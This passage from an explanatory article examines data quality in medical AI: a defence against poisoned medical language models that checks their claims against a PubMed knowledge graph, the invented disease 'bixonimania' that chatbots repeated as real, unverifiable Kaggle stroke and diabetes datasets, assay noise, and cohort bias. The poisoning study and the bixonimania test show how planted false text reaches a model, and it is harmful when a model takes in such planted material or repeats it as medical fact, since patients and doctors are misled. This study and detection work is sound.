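The team also proposed a defence, which leaves the training data alone and checks what the model produces:

1. A second language model (GPT-4 in the study) breaks an answer into simple claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object. "Aspirin relieves headaches" is one such claim.
2. Software looks for a match in a knowledge graph like the one BenevolentAI searched to find baricitinib. This one held 416,302 medical facts extracted from PubMed.
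3. The software flags a passage if it contains a claim with no match.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of warnings that were correct, so these scores imply that about 80% of the warnings were correct.

The share of false warnings would be higher in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer than in a test built around poisoned models. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, about four in five warnings would be false if only one answer in 20 were harmful. A hospital could still use the check to pick out answers for a person to review, but doctors tend to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

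A lot also depends on the graph. When the team substituted a medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, it contained only about 11% of true relationships, so most correct answers would have looked suspect. A new treatment will be missing from any graph until someone adds it. Software compiled the graph from published papers, so the graph can inherit their errors, as Starling's tables can.

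### An eye disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024 a Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at Gothenburg University, invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues they left that the disease wasn't real. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

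By April 2024, several chatbots were presenting bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, while others had asked only about eyelids discoloured by blue light.

A chatbot can pick up a false claim during training, and the claim may then persist until the developer retrains the model. It can also repeat a false claim it finds by searching the web while answering, and that error may disappear once the page is removed. Published accounts of bixonimania often do not distinguish between the two. The newsletter AI Central, for example, attributes the chatbots' answers to training.

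The earliest answers are much more likely to have come from search than from training data. According to their makers, the training text for the models available in April 2024 mostly ended in 2023, before the word existed. Microsoft had built Copilot around its Bing search engine, and Gemini could use Google's. Some of the answers to direct questions may have been guesses, since models sometimes make up meanings for unfamiliar words. But a model can't guess a name that the user never typed, so the answers about eyelids must have drawn on the planted pages.

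Later models may well have learned the word "bixonimania" in training too, because crawlers copy blogs and preprint servers. Checking this would require asking a model about it with search switched off, and Smithsonian magazine doesn't report any such test. Newer models will have another source, since Wikipedia now has a page describing bixonimania as a hoax.

Three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers who cite such papers let AI tools compile their references without reading them. AI Central reports that the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* made inquiries. *Cureus* articles go into PubMed Central, one of the sources that Alber and colleagues count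 as stable, so a developer who used only vetted sources could still have ended up with bixonimania in the training data.

A viral thread in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central traced that number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of any kind ChatGPT receives in a day. Nobody has counted how many people received the false diagnosis or how often chatbots gave it. The OECD logged the case in its database of AI incidents as *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), with a summary labelled "AI generated".

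A hoax is also easiest with an invented word, because no other pages contradict it. A search for bixonimania in April 2024 would have found only the team's own pages, whereas a false claim about diabetes would have had to outrank thousands of accurate ones. The experiment shows that the chatbots failed to detect plain signs of a joke, but it provides little evidence of how they weigh conflicting sources on a real disease.

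### Two tables and 125 studies

Alber and colleagues and Osmanovic Thunström planted false material on purpose. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, found a more ordinary problem while looking for data to build clinical prediction models, which use a patient's details to estimate the chance that the patient has or will develop a disease. He found plenty of data on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where people share datasets and compete to build the best model, but two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, had no indication of where they came from.

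Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, found 125 peer-reviewed studies with prediction models built on either the stroke or the diabetes dataset. The studies' authors came from 32 countries, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles.

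There is evidence that three models were used in clinical practice, but it seems to consist of the authors' own statements. *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, from the retraction news site Retraction Watch, describes one article whose authors planned to use their model at a hospital in Indonesia, another whose authors claimed to have diagnosed a stroke with theirs, and a third about a model for a local heart clinic. Developers turned 11 more models into computer or phone tools, and two of those, both stroke risk calculators, were still online in mid-2026.

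A patent on a medical device, held by Caltech and the University of Southern California, cites the paper on one of the models. The citation doesn't mean that a device runs the model.

The studies spread furthest through review articles, 86 of which cite them. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that "there's a kind of laundering effect", since few readers of a review check where its studies got their data. This could easily happen in stroke research. The systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* draws on ten studies that used Kaggle data and only three that used electronic health records.

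### A check that any reader can make

Gibson and colleagues scored the datasets on nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. Neither dataset satisfied any of the nine. Gary Collins, a co-author of the study, led the work on the checklist.

A reader can make much the same check with the nine questions below, which put the checklist's data requirements into plain words. The right-hand column gives the answers for the stroke data, taken from the description of *Stroke Prediction Dataset* on IEEE DataPort, another repository.

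| Question | What the description gives |
|---|---|
| What kind of source is it (trial, survey, care records), and why did the researchers choose it? | "Confidential Source" |
| When did they collect the data, and how long did they follow people? | Nothing |
| Where did they collect it, and in how many clinics? | Nothing |
| Who could be included, and who couldn't? | Nothing |
| What treatment were the people receiving? | Nothing, beyond whether they had high blood pressure or heart disease |
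| How did anyone define and confirm the outcome? | 1 for a stroke, 0 for none |
| How did anyone measure the other variables? | Names and categories only; glucose has no unit |
| What cleaning or processing has the data had? | Nothing |
| Which values are missing, and how did anyone handle them? | "Unknown" for some people's smoking status |

The row on outcomes matters most for patients. The data record whether each person had a stroke but not when, so nobody can tell from the table whether the glucose readings came before or after it. A stroke can itself raise blood sugar. If the readings came afterwards, a model trained on them has learned what stroke patients look like in hospital, and doctors can't use it to warn people before a stroke.

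Below "Confidential Source", the description limits the data to educational use and includes a request that researchers who use them credit the author. Many researchers seem to have noticed this request but not the restriction.

Some papers gave unsupported accounts of where the stroke data came from. According to Retraction Watch, two papers attributed it to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers, and others to "prestigious healthcare organizations" or to health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. These accounts can't all be true, because the papers used the same file. One group of researchers admitted that they didn't know the data's origin but made clinical recommendations anyway.

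### Warning signs in the numbers

Even without a description, the data themselves looked odd. They contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values.

Real patients sometimes match on a few details, such as two women of 62 who both smoke and have high blood pressure. They are much less likely to also have the same average glucose and body mass index to the decimal place, so thousands of such matches point to copying or to software that generated the rows. Duplicates also inflate a model's test results. Developers normally hold back part of the data for testing, and if a copy of a test patient is in the training data, the model can get the right answer by matching the two rows.

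Care records usually have many gaps because doctors mostly test people who seem ill. A table with nearly every value for nearly every person therefore suggests either a planned study, which someone should be able to name, or data that nobody collected from patients.

These signs don't prove fabrication. Somebody could have started with genuine records, copied some rows to balance the numbers of sick and healthy people, and deleted the incomplete ones. Gibson and colleagues make the weaker claim that nobody can verify the data, which is enough for their purpose. The resulting models may still be of some use, since even a made-up table could show strokes becoming more common with age. But a doctor has no way to know which of a model's other conclusions are based on real patients.

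Standard data preparation can also remove warning signs such as duplicates and missing values. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, a newer collection in the Mendeley Data repository, merges several Kaggle datasets on stroke and heart disease. Its makers deleted the duplicates and filled in the missing values with estimates. Anyone who sees only the merged version will find a clean table with a reputable-sounding title and no visible duplicates or gaps.

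The study doesn't show that any patient came to harm. It also can't show how common the problem is, because the team chose these two datasets because they looked suspicious. Barnett has since announced an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets to find out.

### The "droopy" photographs

While the study was under review, Barnett and Gibson searched Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke" and found an even stranger case. A December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* described a system to detect strokes in real time from people's faces. One of its training sets was a Kaggle folder named "droopy", whose creator said the 1,024 images in it showed different patients.

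One folder of photographs for training models to detect stroke included two of Sylvester Stallone, one as Rambo and one on a red carpet. George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig also appeared more than once, often in repeated copies of the same picture. Many of the other photographs showed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the facial nerve that doctors need to tell apart from stroke. A model trained on this folder would therefore learn to mistake Bell's palsy for stroke. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, a scathing blog post by Smut Clyde (2026), quotes the creator's fairly open explanation that he had collected the pictures from Google Images for an experiment in generating images.

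Kaggle responded to the complaints by saying that it relies on its users to describe where their data come from. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site, but are meant for testing and developing models and shouldn't serve as "primary evidence" in medicine. The stroke and diabetes tables stayed on the site because they broke no rules. When Gibson pressed the point, a representative replied, "It's unclear what response you are looking for from this request."

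Kaggle's defence is partly right. Made-up data are useful for teaching and for testing software, and a website can't control what people do with a file after downloading it. But the defence holds only if users can tell that the data are made up, and the page for the stroke table attributed its data to a "confidential source".

Kaggle eventually removed the droopy folder over copyright, after months of complaints that the data were scientific nonsense had achieved nothing. Barnett had matched four of its photographs, some apparently of a child, to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. He told the journal, which complained to Kaggle, and the folder was gone by July 2026. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* notes that visitors now get an error page with no explanation. Barnett says he will use copyright in future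 complaints.

### Retractions

*Scientific Reports* retracted the droopy paper on 29 June 2026. QUT (2026), Gibson's university, counted seven retractions by 10 July among the 125 studies that used the stroke and diabetes tables, or fewer than 6%. The publishers Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI had all said they were investigating others.

Retraction hasn't stopped people from using the data. One author whose work was questioned defended it by listing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. In July, a new preprint justified its choice of the stroke table by noting that more than 100 papers had used it. That number came from Barnett's work, which had counted the papers to warn people against using the table.

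In a similar earlier case, a retired engineer collected 2,940 photographs of children from websites, labelled half of them autistic and put them on Kaggle. Dominy reports in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* that over 90 papers had used the images by December 2025, when a reviewer's complaint led to investigations and dozens of retractions. Kaggle took the collection down, but according to Smut Clyde, other users had already copied it to Kaggle and elsewhere, and one copy had grown to 3,374 images.

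In two cases from November 2026, the original data were sound and the problems arose later. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers on models trained to read blood groups from fingerprints. The prints seem to come from a collection that never recorded blood groups, so somebody must have added the labels afterwards. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (2026), Wolsink reports finding three papers that used one of her public datasets to detect lies from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. She knew her dataset contained no EEG, and a decision to retract came three days after she posted a comment.

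Wolsink's dataset differs from Kaggle's stroke table, which is still online, mostly in its provenance. Wolsink's dataset had a known owner who could say with authority what was in it. Nobody can do that for the stroke table, so for each paper that uses it, publishers have had to ask the researchers where the data came from, wait for an answer, and decide what to do when none came.

### What can be fixed

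Developers of language models can filter their training data. Leaving out The Pile's seven unmoderated sources would remove about a quarter of its medical mentions, but also some useful material. Social media can be a useful source, for example, and some pathology models have learned from images that doctors shared there. Developers can also drop retracted papers, which Retraction Watch lists in a database. Neither step would have excluded most of the 125 Kaggle studies, which appeared in peer-reviewed journals and have not been retracted.

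In some cases, reading the text works better than judging the source. Any current language model would presumably find the sentence in the bixonimania preprints that admits to the hoax if it were told to look for signs of one. This check will miss forgeries that contain no clues, as well as honest mistakes.

Errors from web search are quicker to fix than errors from training data because a developer can restrict medical answers to approved sites, or show users the source of each claim, without retraining the model. However, approved sites are slower to cover new findings.

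Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require provenance reporting for datasets, and they think nobody should use a prediction model based only on unreliable data to decide on a patient's care. A form with the nine questions would have excluded the stroke table at the first question. It wouldn't exclude data from someone willing to write "clinics in Bangladesh", so the answers need to include details an editor can check, such as the hospital's name, the ethics approval number and a contact person.

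Felix Ritchie, a data researcher at the University of the West of England, would go further and set up a register of validated datasets. His Five Safes framework, which Australia has written into law, covers the project, the people using the data, the data, where they are stored and the results. Ritchie would have journals enforce the use of validated data: "Unless you use a validated data set, you're not getting published, mate." This would probably work, since researchers used the Kaggle tables in order to publish. It would also favour those who can afford good data. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada employs full-time staff to validate data before adding them to its collection, and few volunteers on Kaggle could do the same.

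Dominy's article also suggests storing registered data on a blockchain, which makes later tampering easy to detect. That would help with the fingerprints, where somebody seems to have added labels to a genuine collection. It would not help with the stroke table, because a blockchain can't show whether a file was made up before it was registered.

Repositories could easily refuse to list a health dataset as clinical until its uploader names a source, mark synthetic data both on the page and in the file, and replace a removed dataset with a notice so that readers of old papers learn what happened to it. Kaggle told Gibson that it was looking for better ways to highlight synthetic data. It also rewards people with rankings and badges for uploading popular datasets, and Barnett thinks this encourages them to post whatever will attract downloads. Kaggle could easily add a badge for complete documentation.

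## How far laboratory and patient measurements can be trusted

The source of the numbers in Kaggle's stroke table is unknown. A reading from a named laboratory has a known source, but it can still be wrong. Instrument readings depend on a sample's age and preparation as well as the patient's biology, and a dataset describes only the people who came to be measured. The resulting errors range from trivial to large enough to reverse a conclusion.

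### The same drug test in different laboratories

The most common measurement in drug chemistry is the IC50, the concentration at which a compound halves a protein's activity. Chemists compare IC50s on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 0.3 is roughly a factor of two and a difference of 1 is a factor of ten. ChEMBL holds more than 85,000 IC50 assays, each a single test run on a set of compounds. Over 60,000 of them cover fewer than ten compounds and only 54 cover more than 500, so anyone who wants thousands of examples for one protein has to pool results from many laboratories.

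In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, Landrum and Riniker (2024) estimated the noise from combining assays by searching ChEMBL for compounds that two assays had tested against the same protein. The two values differed by more than a factor of two in 64% of cases and by more than a factor of ten in 27%. These figures exclude pairs that matched exactly, which were probably one value copied from paper to paper, and pairs that differed by exactly a factor of 1,000, which were probably copies with a unit error.

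Results from a single laboratory agree much better than results pooled from many. *Lo-Hi* (2023), a benchmark for drug-discovery models, quotes a standard deviation of about 0.20 log units when one laboratory repeats a test on the same compound and protein, and 0.68 across the pooled data in ChEMBL. On those figures, ordinary scatter within a laboratory accounts for less than a tenth of the error variance (the square of the standard deviation) in pooled data. The rest comes from combining laboratories and methods.

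Some of the disagreement isn't error at all. Many drugs work by competing with the protein's natural substrate, the molecule it normally acts on, so a chemist who adds more substrate needs more drug to halve the activity. For a drug of this kind,

IC50 = Ki × (1 + S/Km)

where Ki measures how tightly the drug binds, S is the substrate concentration and Km is the concentration at which the protein works at half its top speed. Suppose one laboratory sets S equal to Km and another uses nine times as much. The first will report an IC50 of twice Ki and the second an IC50 of ten times Ki, so two flawless experiments differ by a factor of five.

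Using the formula to put both results on the same scale requires the substrate concentration and an estimate of Km, which changes with temperature, acidity and salt. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains that these requirements generally make the conversion impossible with ChEMBL data. Model builders often assume that IC50 and Ki are equal, or that IC50 is twice Ki. The second assumption is right only if every laboratory chose a substrate concentration equal to Km.

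Landrum and Riniker then kept only pairs of assays that matched on recorded conditions such as organism and cell type. The share of pairs that differed by more than a factor of ten fell from 27% to 13%, but 48% still differed by more than a factor of two. The strict rules also discarded almost 99% of the data, leaving 340 of about 38,000 compounds.

Many developers try to avoid the problem by sorting compounds into "active" and "inactive", but this helps only partly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of assays in the loosely pooled data scored between 0.50 and 0.56, depending on the cutoff the researchers used.

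### Batch effects

A batch effect is a difference between measurements caused by the day, the machine or the handling. Laboratories that measure blood proteins run samples on plates, trays that go through the machine together, and the readings shift slightly from one plate to the next. *Effects of in vitro hemolysis and repeated freeze-thaw cycles* cites a median variation of 5% between plates for the newest version of SomaScan, one of the two main systems for measuring thousands of blood proteins at once.

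A 5% shift does little harm if it affects everybody alike, but a lot if the batches match the groups being compared. If a hospital sends its dementia patients' blood to the laboratory in spring and its healthy volunteers' blood in autumn, a model can separate the two groups by season and appear to detect dementia. More samples on the same schedule would only make the false pattern clearer. Mixing patients and volunteers on every plate prevents this, but users can check for mixing only if the dataset records each sample's plate.

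Differences can also arise before a sample reaches the machine. In *Large-scale plasma proteomics comparisons through genetics and disease associations*, Eldjarn, Ferkingstad and colleagues (2023), at the Amgen subsidiary deCODE genetics in Iceland, found that the time since the blood draw affected the readings for many proteins, though usually not by much. They also tested a final step that SomaScan's maker recommends, which rescales each person's readings so that their median matches a reference. The median correlation between readings of two different proteins was 0.42 without that step and about zero with it.

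So something common to the whole tube was pushing many readings up or down together. The rescaling removes this shared effect, whether it came from how the sample was handled or from something real about the person, such as how well the kidneys clear proteins from the blood.

The same fault can be hidden in perturbation screens. In the common kind of screen, a virus carries a guide, a short piece of RNA that switches off one gene, into a limited number of cells. Those cells divide for days before a machine reads their gene activity. To check whether an effect is real, analysts randomly split the cells that carry a given guide into two halves and see whether both show the same change.

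All the descendants of one infected cell form a clone, and each clone has its own pattern of gene activity unrelated to the guide. Two random halves of the cells contain members of the same clones, so agreement between the halves is not independent confirmation.

Huang (2026), in *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens*, measured the effect in a large screen of human T cells from four donors. Some guides targeted genes that T cells don't use, so they shouldn't have changed anything. When the cells were split into random halves, 96–100% of these perturbations appeared to shift gene activity in the same direction in both halves. When the two halves carried different guides against the same gene, and so came from different infected cells, the share fell to 48–55%, about what chance would give.

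Measuring more cells didn't remove the shared error. In one donor, the correlation between random halves of these empty perturbations rose from 0.08 to 0.24 as the number of cells in each half rose from 23 to 92, because the random noise shrank and the shared error did not. To confirm that clones were responsible, Huang used a natural marker. Each T cell permanently expresses one of two versions of part of its receptor, and its descendants express the same version, so sorting cells by version gives two halves with no clone in common. Sorting them this way removed most of the excess agreement.

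The problem was much smaller in cell lines, which supply nearly all of today's perturbation data. In these lines, 60% to 76% of guides with no target showed effects in the same direction in both halves. Cells taken from people gave more misleading results, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants data closer to patients.

### Two instruments, one blood sample

Olink, the other main system for measuring blood proteins, supplied the data for UK Biobank's pilot. It uses a pair of antibodies for each protein and registers the protein only when both attach. SomaScan uses a single aptamer, a short strand of DNA folded into a shape that grips the protein. Eldjarn and colleagues had blood from 1,514 Icelanders measured on both systems and compared 1,848 matching pairs of tests.

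The median correlation between the two systems' measurements was 0.33. Correlations clustered just above zero and just below 0.6, so the measurements broadly agree for some proteins and not at all for others. *Comparative studies of 2168 plasma proteins measured by two affinity-based platforms* found a median of 0.29 in 3,976 Chinese adults. According to the review *High-Multiplex Proteomics*, agreement is good for GDF15, a marker of heart disease, and poor for TNF-alpha and IL-10, two proteins that are very important in inflammation research.

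Random error can't account for this disagreement, because on each system two readings of the same sample varied only about a third as much as readings from two people picked at random. The disagreement must come mostly from what the tests detect. *Machine learning cross-platform proteomic imputation enables protein quality scoring* explains that both systems measure binding and infer the protein from it, so they can give wrong readings when a probe binds the wrong molecule or when a genetic variant changes the protein's shape.

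| Eldjarn and colleagues' comparison | Olink | SomaScan |
|---|---|---|
| Median variation between repeat readings of one sample | 16.5% | 9.9% |
| Tests with genetic evidence that they detect the right protein | 72% | 43% |
| The same, for proteins that both systems measure | 80% | 60% |
| Odds of Alzheimer's disease for each step up in NFL | 1.64 times | 0.53 times |

If a genetic variant in or near a protein's own gene shifts the reading, the test is probably detecting that protein. By this standard, Olink measures the intended protein more often than SomaScan, but SomaScan gives more consistent readings. A laboratory that chose on reliability alone would therefore choose SomaScan, even though for some proteins it consistently measures something else.

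The most alarming row of the table is the last, which covers neurofilament light (NFL), a protein that damaged nerve cells release. High NFL levels are associated with advanced Alzheimer's disease, and Olink's readings fit this. SomaScan's readings were also strongly linked to the disease, but in the opposite direction, and the two systems' readings barely correlated (0.06). A third method, Simoa, agreed closely with Olink and not at all with SomaScan. Eldjarn and colleagues don't know what SomaScan's test is detecting.

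A dementia model trained on one system and run on the other could therefore treat a warning sign as a sign of lower risk. A model trained and used on SomaScan alone might still work well, because whatever the test picks up does track the disease. Similarly, the Chinese study found that adding proteins from either system to the usual risk factors for heart disease raised the accuracy of prediction by nearly the same amount, from 0.845 to 0.862 with Olink and to 0.863 with SomaScan (0.5 is guessing). So a reading can help predict disease even when it is labelled as the wrong protein, but a drug company that picked its target from the label would pursue the wrong protein.

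Some researchers use mass spectrometry, which identifies protein fragments by their mass, as an independent check. *Comparative evaluation of Olink Explore 3072 and mass spectrometry with peptide fractionation* reports median correlations with Olink of 0.59 to 0.72, depending on which proteins are compared. Earlier studies found only 0.27 to 0.56 for the same sets of proteins. Agreement between two methods evidently depends on how well each laboratory carries them out, so one comparison isn't enough to judge how far a system can be trusted.

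### Blank values

Hudson points out that a protein missing from a table may be present but undetected. Eldjarn and colleagues found that a substantial number of Olink's tests gave many people readings below the limit of detection. Those tests also tended to be the least repeatable.

How an analyst handles readings below the detection limit can change the result. Suppose five people have true levels of 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2.0 and 4.0, and the instrument can't detect anything below 1. The true average is 1.6. Dropping the two undetected people gives 2.4, and entering zero for them gives 1.44. Entering half the detection limit gives 1.64, which is close only because the two hidden values average 0.4, near the 0.5 entered for them. If a second laboratory's instrument has a lower limit, the same five people can produce a different average, and a model may fit the difference as if it were biological.

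The blood proteins that dementia researchers most want to study are probably among the least consistently measured. Olink and SomaScan measurements agreed least for the scarcest proteins, and their median correlation for proteins typical of the brain was at most 0.15.

Blanks in care records are hard to interpret because they usually mean that a doctor saw no reason to order the test. A model can learn from the fact that a test is missing, and this may even improve its predictions until the hospital starts testing everyone.

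### The noise ceiling

If the values in a test set contain error, even a perfect model will not match them exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score such a model could get, and it follows from how well repeat measurements agree:

1. Treat each measured value as the true value plus a random error. Across all samples, let the true values have variance *s*² and the errors variance *e*².
2. Measure every sample twice. The two sets of readings share the true values but not the errors, so their correlation is *R* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²). This is the reliability.
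3. Now suppose a model predicts every true value exactly. Its predictions have variance *s*², and they share all of it with the measured values.
4. Their correlation is the shared variance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which is *s*² / (*s* × √(*s*² + *e*²)). This simplifies to √*R*.

With *R* = 0.64, a perfect model can reach a correlation of only 0.80. A model that scores 0.72 on this benchmark has reached 90% of that limit, although 0.72 might look mediocre by itself.

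*R* is the limit on *R*², the share of the variance that a model explains, but people often take it as the highest possible correlation. When *R* is 0.64, they would call a model with a correlation of 0.64 perfect, although it explains 41% of the variance out of a possible 64%. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this mistake in studies of brain recordings, where the mathematics is the same. *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) derives a limit on *R*² for biological data that also depends only on the noise and the variance of the measurements.

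The ceiling rises if a laboratory measures each sample several times and averages the results. Averaging *n* readings divides the error variance by *n*, so four readings per sample would raise the ceiling in the example above from 0.80 to 0.94. The ceiling falls if the model gives different answers on different runs, as language models often do. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the reliability of the measurements by that of the model before taking the square root. If the model's answers from separate runs correlate at 0.81, the ceiling drops from 0.80 to 0.72.

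Adding more samples of the same quality doesn't raise the ceiling on a model's score, though it lets researchers estimate that ceiling more precisely. Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024) show in *Are we fitting data or noise?* that widening the range of values raises the ceiling. They assumed the same measurement error for two collections of drug-binding data, and the ceiling was 0.89 for the one spanning 6 log units and 0.95 for the one spanning 9.75. Adding some extremely weak and some extremely strong compounds to a benchmark can therefore raise the possible score without improving any measurement.

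They worked out limits for nine datasets in chemistry and compared them with the best published models. Five of the comparisons are below.

| Dataset | Score | Limit set by measurement error | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an Alzheimer's target (BACE-1), yes or no | Ranking accuracy, higher is better | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Passage through gut cells (Caco-2) | Average error, lower is better | 0.34 | 0.27 |
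| Passage through an artificial membrane | Variance explained, higher is better | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Solubility in water | Average error, lower is better | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Lipophilicity (preference for fat over water) | Average error, lower is better | 0.27 | 0.47 |

The first three models match or beat a limit that no model should beat. Crusius and colleagues suggest that these models may be fitting noise. A fourth model, which predicts the yields of chemical reactions, came close to its limit. A less worrying explanation is that the researchers had to estimate the measurement errors, and if an estimate is too high, a good model can appear to beat the limit. A laboratory may also make the same systematic error in the training and test data, and a model can learn that error. In any of these cases, a further improvement in the score is poor evidence of a better model.

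*AssayBench* (2026) asks language models to predict the results of cell screens, and there, by contrast, data quality did not limit the scores of the models tested. Using one run of an experiment to predict a repeat of it scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro, the best language model in the comparison. Stronger models have come out since.

The derivation depends on step 2, which assumes that repeat readings have independent errors. Huang's T cells violate that assumption, because random halves of the cells with empty perturbations correlated at up to 0.24. The usual correction for using only half the cells each time, 2*R* / (1 + *R*), turns this into a reliability of 0.39. Its square root gives a ceiling of 0.62 for perturbations that do nothing, when the true ceiling is zero.

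This affects published results because cell-eval, a standard evaluation tool, uses random halves to set its limits. Shared clones can also inflate the models' scores. Models that use a perturbation's effect in resting T cells to predict its effect in stimulated ones scored well even on perturbations that should have no effect. One of these models, STATE, lost its advantage when Huang tested it against cells from a separate infection.

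The ceiling also does not show whether an instrument measures the right thing. Repeat readings imply that Olink and SomaScan each have a typical reliability of roughly 0.9. If both systems measured the same proteins that well, their readings would correlate at about 0.9, but they correlate at 0.33.

### How often published findings replicate

A laboratory finding usually rests on a comparison between small groups of animals or dishes of cells, so measurement errors carry over into the conclusions. The largest test of such findings in cancer research is the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but managed only 50 from 23 papers. The original papers often didn't describe the methods fully, and the original researchers didn't always share their data or materials.

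Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, found that where the original papers had reported an effect, the median effect in the repeat experiments was 85% smaller. They judged each repeat by five criteria, such as whether it gave a statistically significant result in the same direction, and 46% of the effects they could score met at least three. If the original results had been accurate, about 87% of the positive ones should have been significant again in the same direction, but only 43% were.

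The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative took a broader sample of ordinary laboratory work. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* covers three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity and a maze that gauges anxiety in rodents. A network of 56 laboratories repeated experiments that used these methods, and an independent committee accepted the repeats of 47 experiments as valid. Between 15% and 45% of the 47 replicated, depending on the criterion. The original effects were typically 60% larger than those in the repeats, and the original measurements varied 60% less.

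That last figure is suspicious, because it is odd for a first attempt to be so much more consistent than a careful repeat. Some laboratories may have published only their most consistent runs. Others may have counted several readings from one dish as separate experiments, which is the same mistake as treating cells from one clone as independent.

Drug companies have reported even lower rates. Bayer confirmed 25% of the promising findings it checked and Amgen 11%, but they released little detail. A better-documented case involves amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. The ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 drugs that earlier studies had found to slow the disease in mice, and none worked. Eight had already failed in trials involving thousands of patients.

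These results can arise even when instruments are accurate and readings are reported honestly. If many laboratories run small, noisy experiments and journals prefer striking results, the published effects will be too large. A repeat can also fail because the second laboratory did something differently. Replication rates are therefore a stronger argument against learning from papers than against learning from measurements. A purpose-built dataset keeps the perturbations that had no effect, so a model can learn from them. Errington and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 original results that reported no effect held up, though 15 is a small sample.

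### Who gets measured

Even accurate measurements misrepresent a disease if the people tested are not representative of the population. UK Biobank recruited its volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 70, between 2006 and 2010. On average they are richer, better educated and healthier than the general population, and a larger share of them are white British.

Delphi-2M, which predicts a person's future illnesses, shows how such gaps pass into a model. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to process medical histories instead of sentences. Each diagnosis is a "word" with an age attached, and the model estimates which of 1,256 diagnoses, or death, will come next and when. They trained it on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers.

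The model's score averaged 0.76 on volunteers whose data weren't used in training. This score is the chance that the model ranks a person who gets the disease above someone of the same sex and similar age who doesn't. It fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The model predicted heart disease and dementia as well as the risk calculators doctors use, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar.

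The team then ran the unaltered model on the records of 1.93 million Danes. Denmark's registries cover the whole population, so nobody had to volunteer. The average score was 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable test on UK Biobank. The Danish data lacked weight, smoking and alcohol use, so part of the small drop may be due to this missing information rather than to who volunteered for UK Biobank.

This is good evidence that the model learned real patterns of disease, but the score measures only the order in which it ranks people. Suppose that volunteers get some disease half as often as everybody else, and the model therefore predicts half the true risk for everyone. The ranking and the score would stay the same, but a health service that used the model to plan hospital beds would provide half as many as it needed for that disease. Shmatko and colleagues suggest using such models to forecast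 the burden of disease, and for that purpose the absolute numbers matter most.

They found two other distortions. Volunteers had to be alive to enrol, so their histories contain no deaths before recruitment, and then deaths suddenly begin. A model can wrongly attribute this jump to something that staff recorded on the day a person joined. Fatal diseases such as cancers also look rarer than they are, because only survivors could enrol.

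The other problem comes from the sources of the records. UK Biobank's health data combine family doctors' notes, hospital admissions, death and cancer registries and volunteers' own reports, but not every source covers every person for every year. If a volunteer's hospital records are missing, so are all the diagnoses that appear only there. Delphi-2M learned this pattern, and for diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher in people who already had some other hospital record.

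Part of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but part of it reflects whose records UK Biobank had obtained. For example, hospitals make 93% of the diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, and the model's estimated rate was eight times higher in people with a hospital history.

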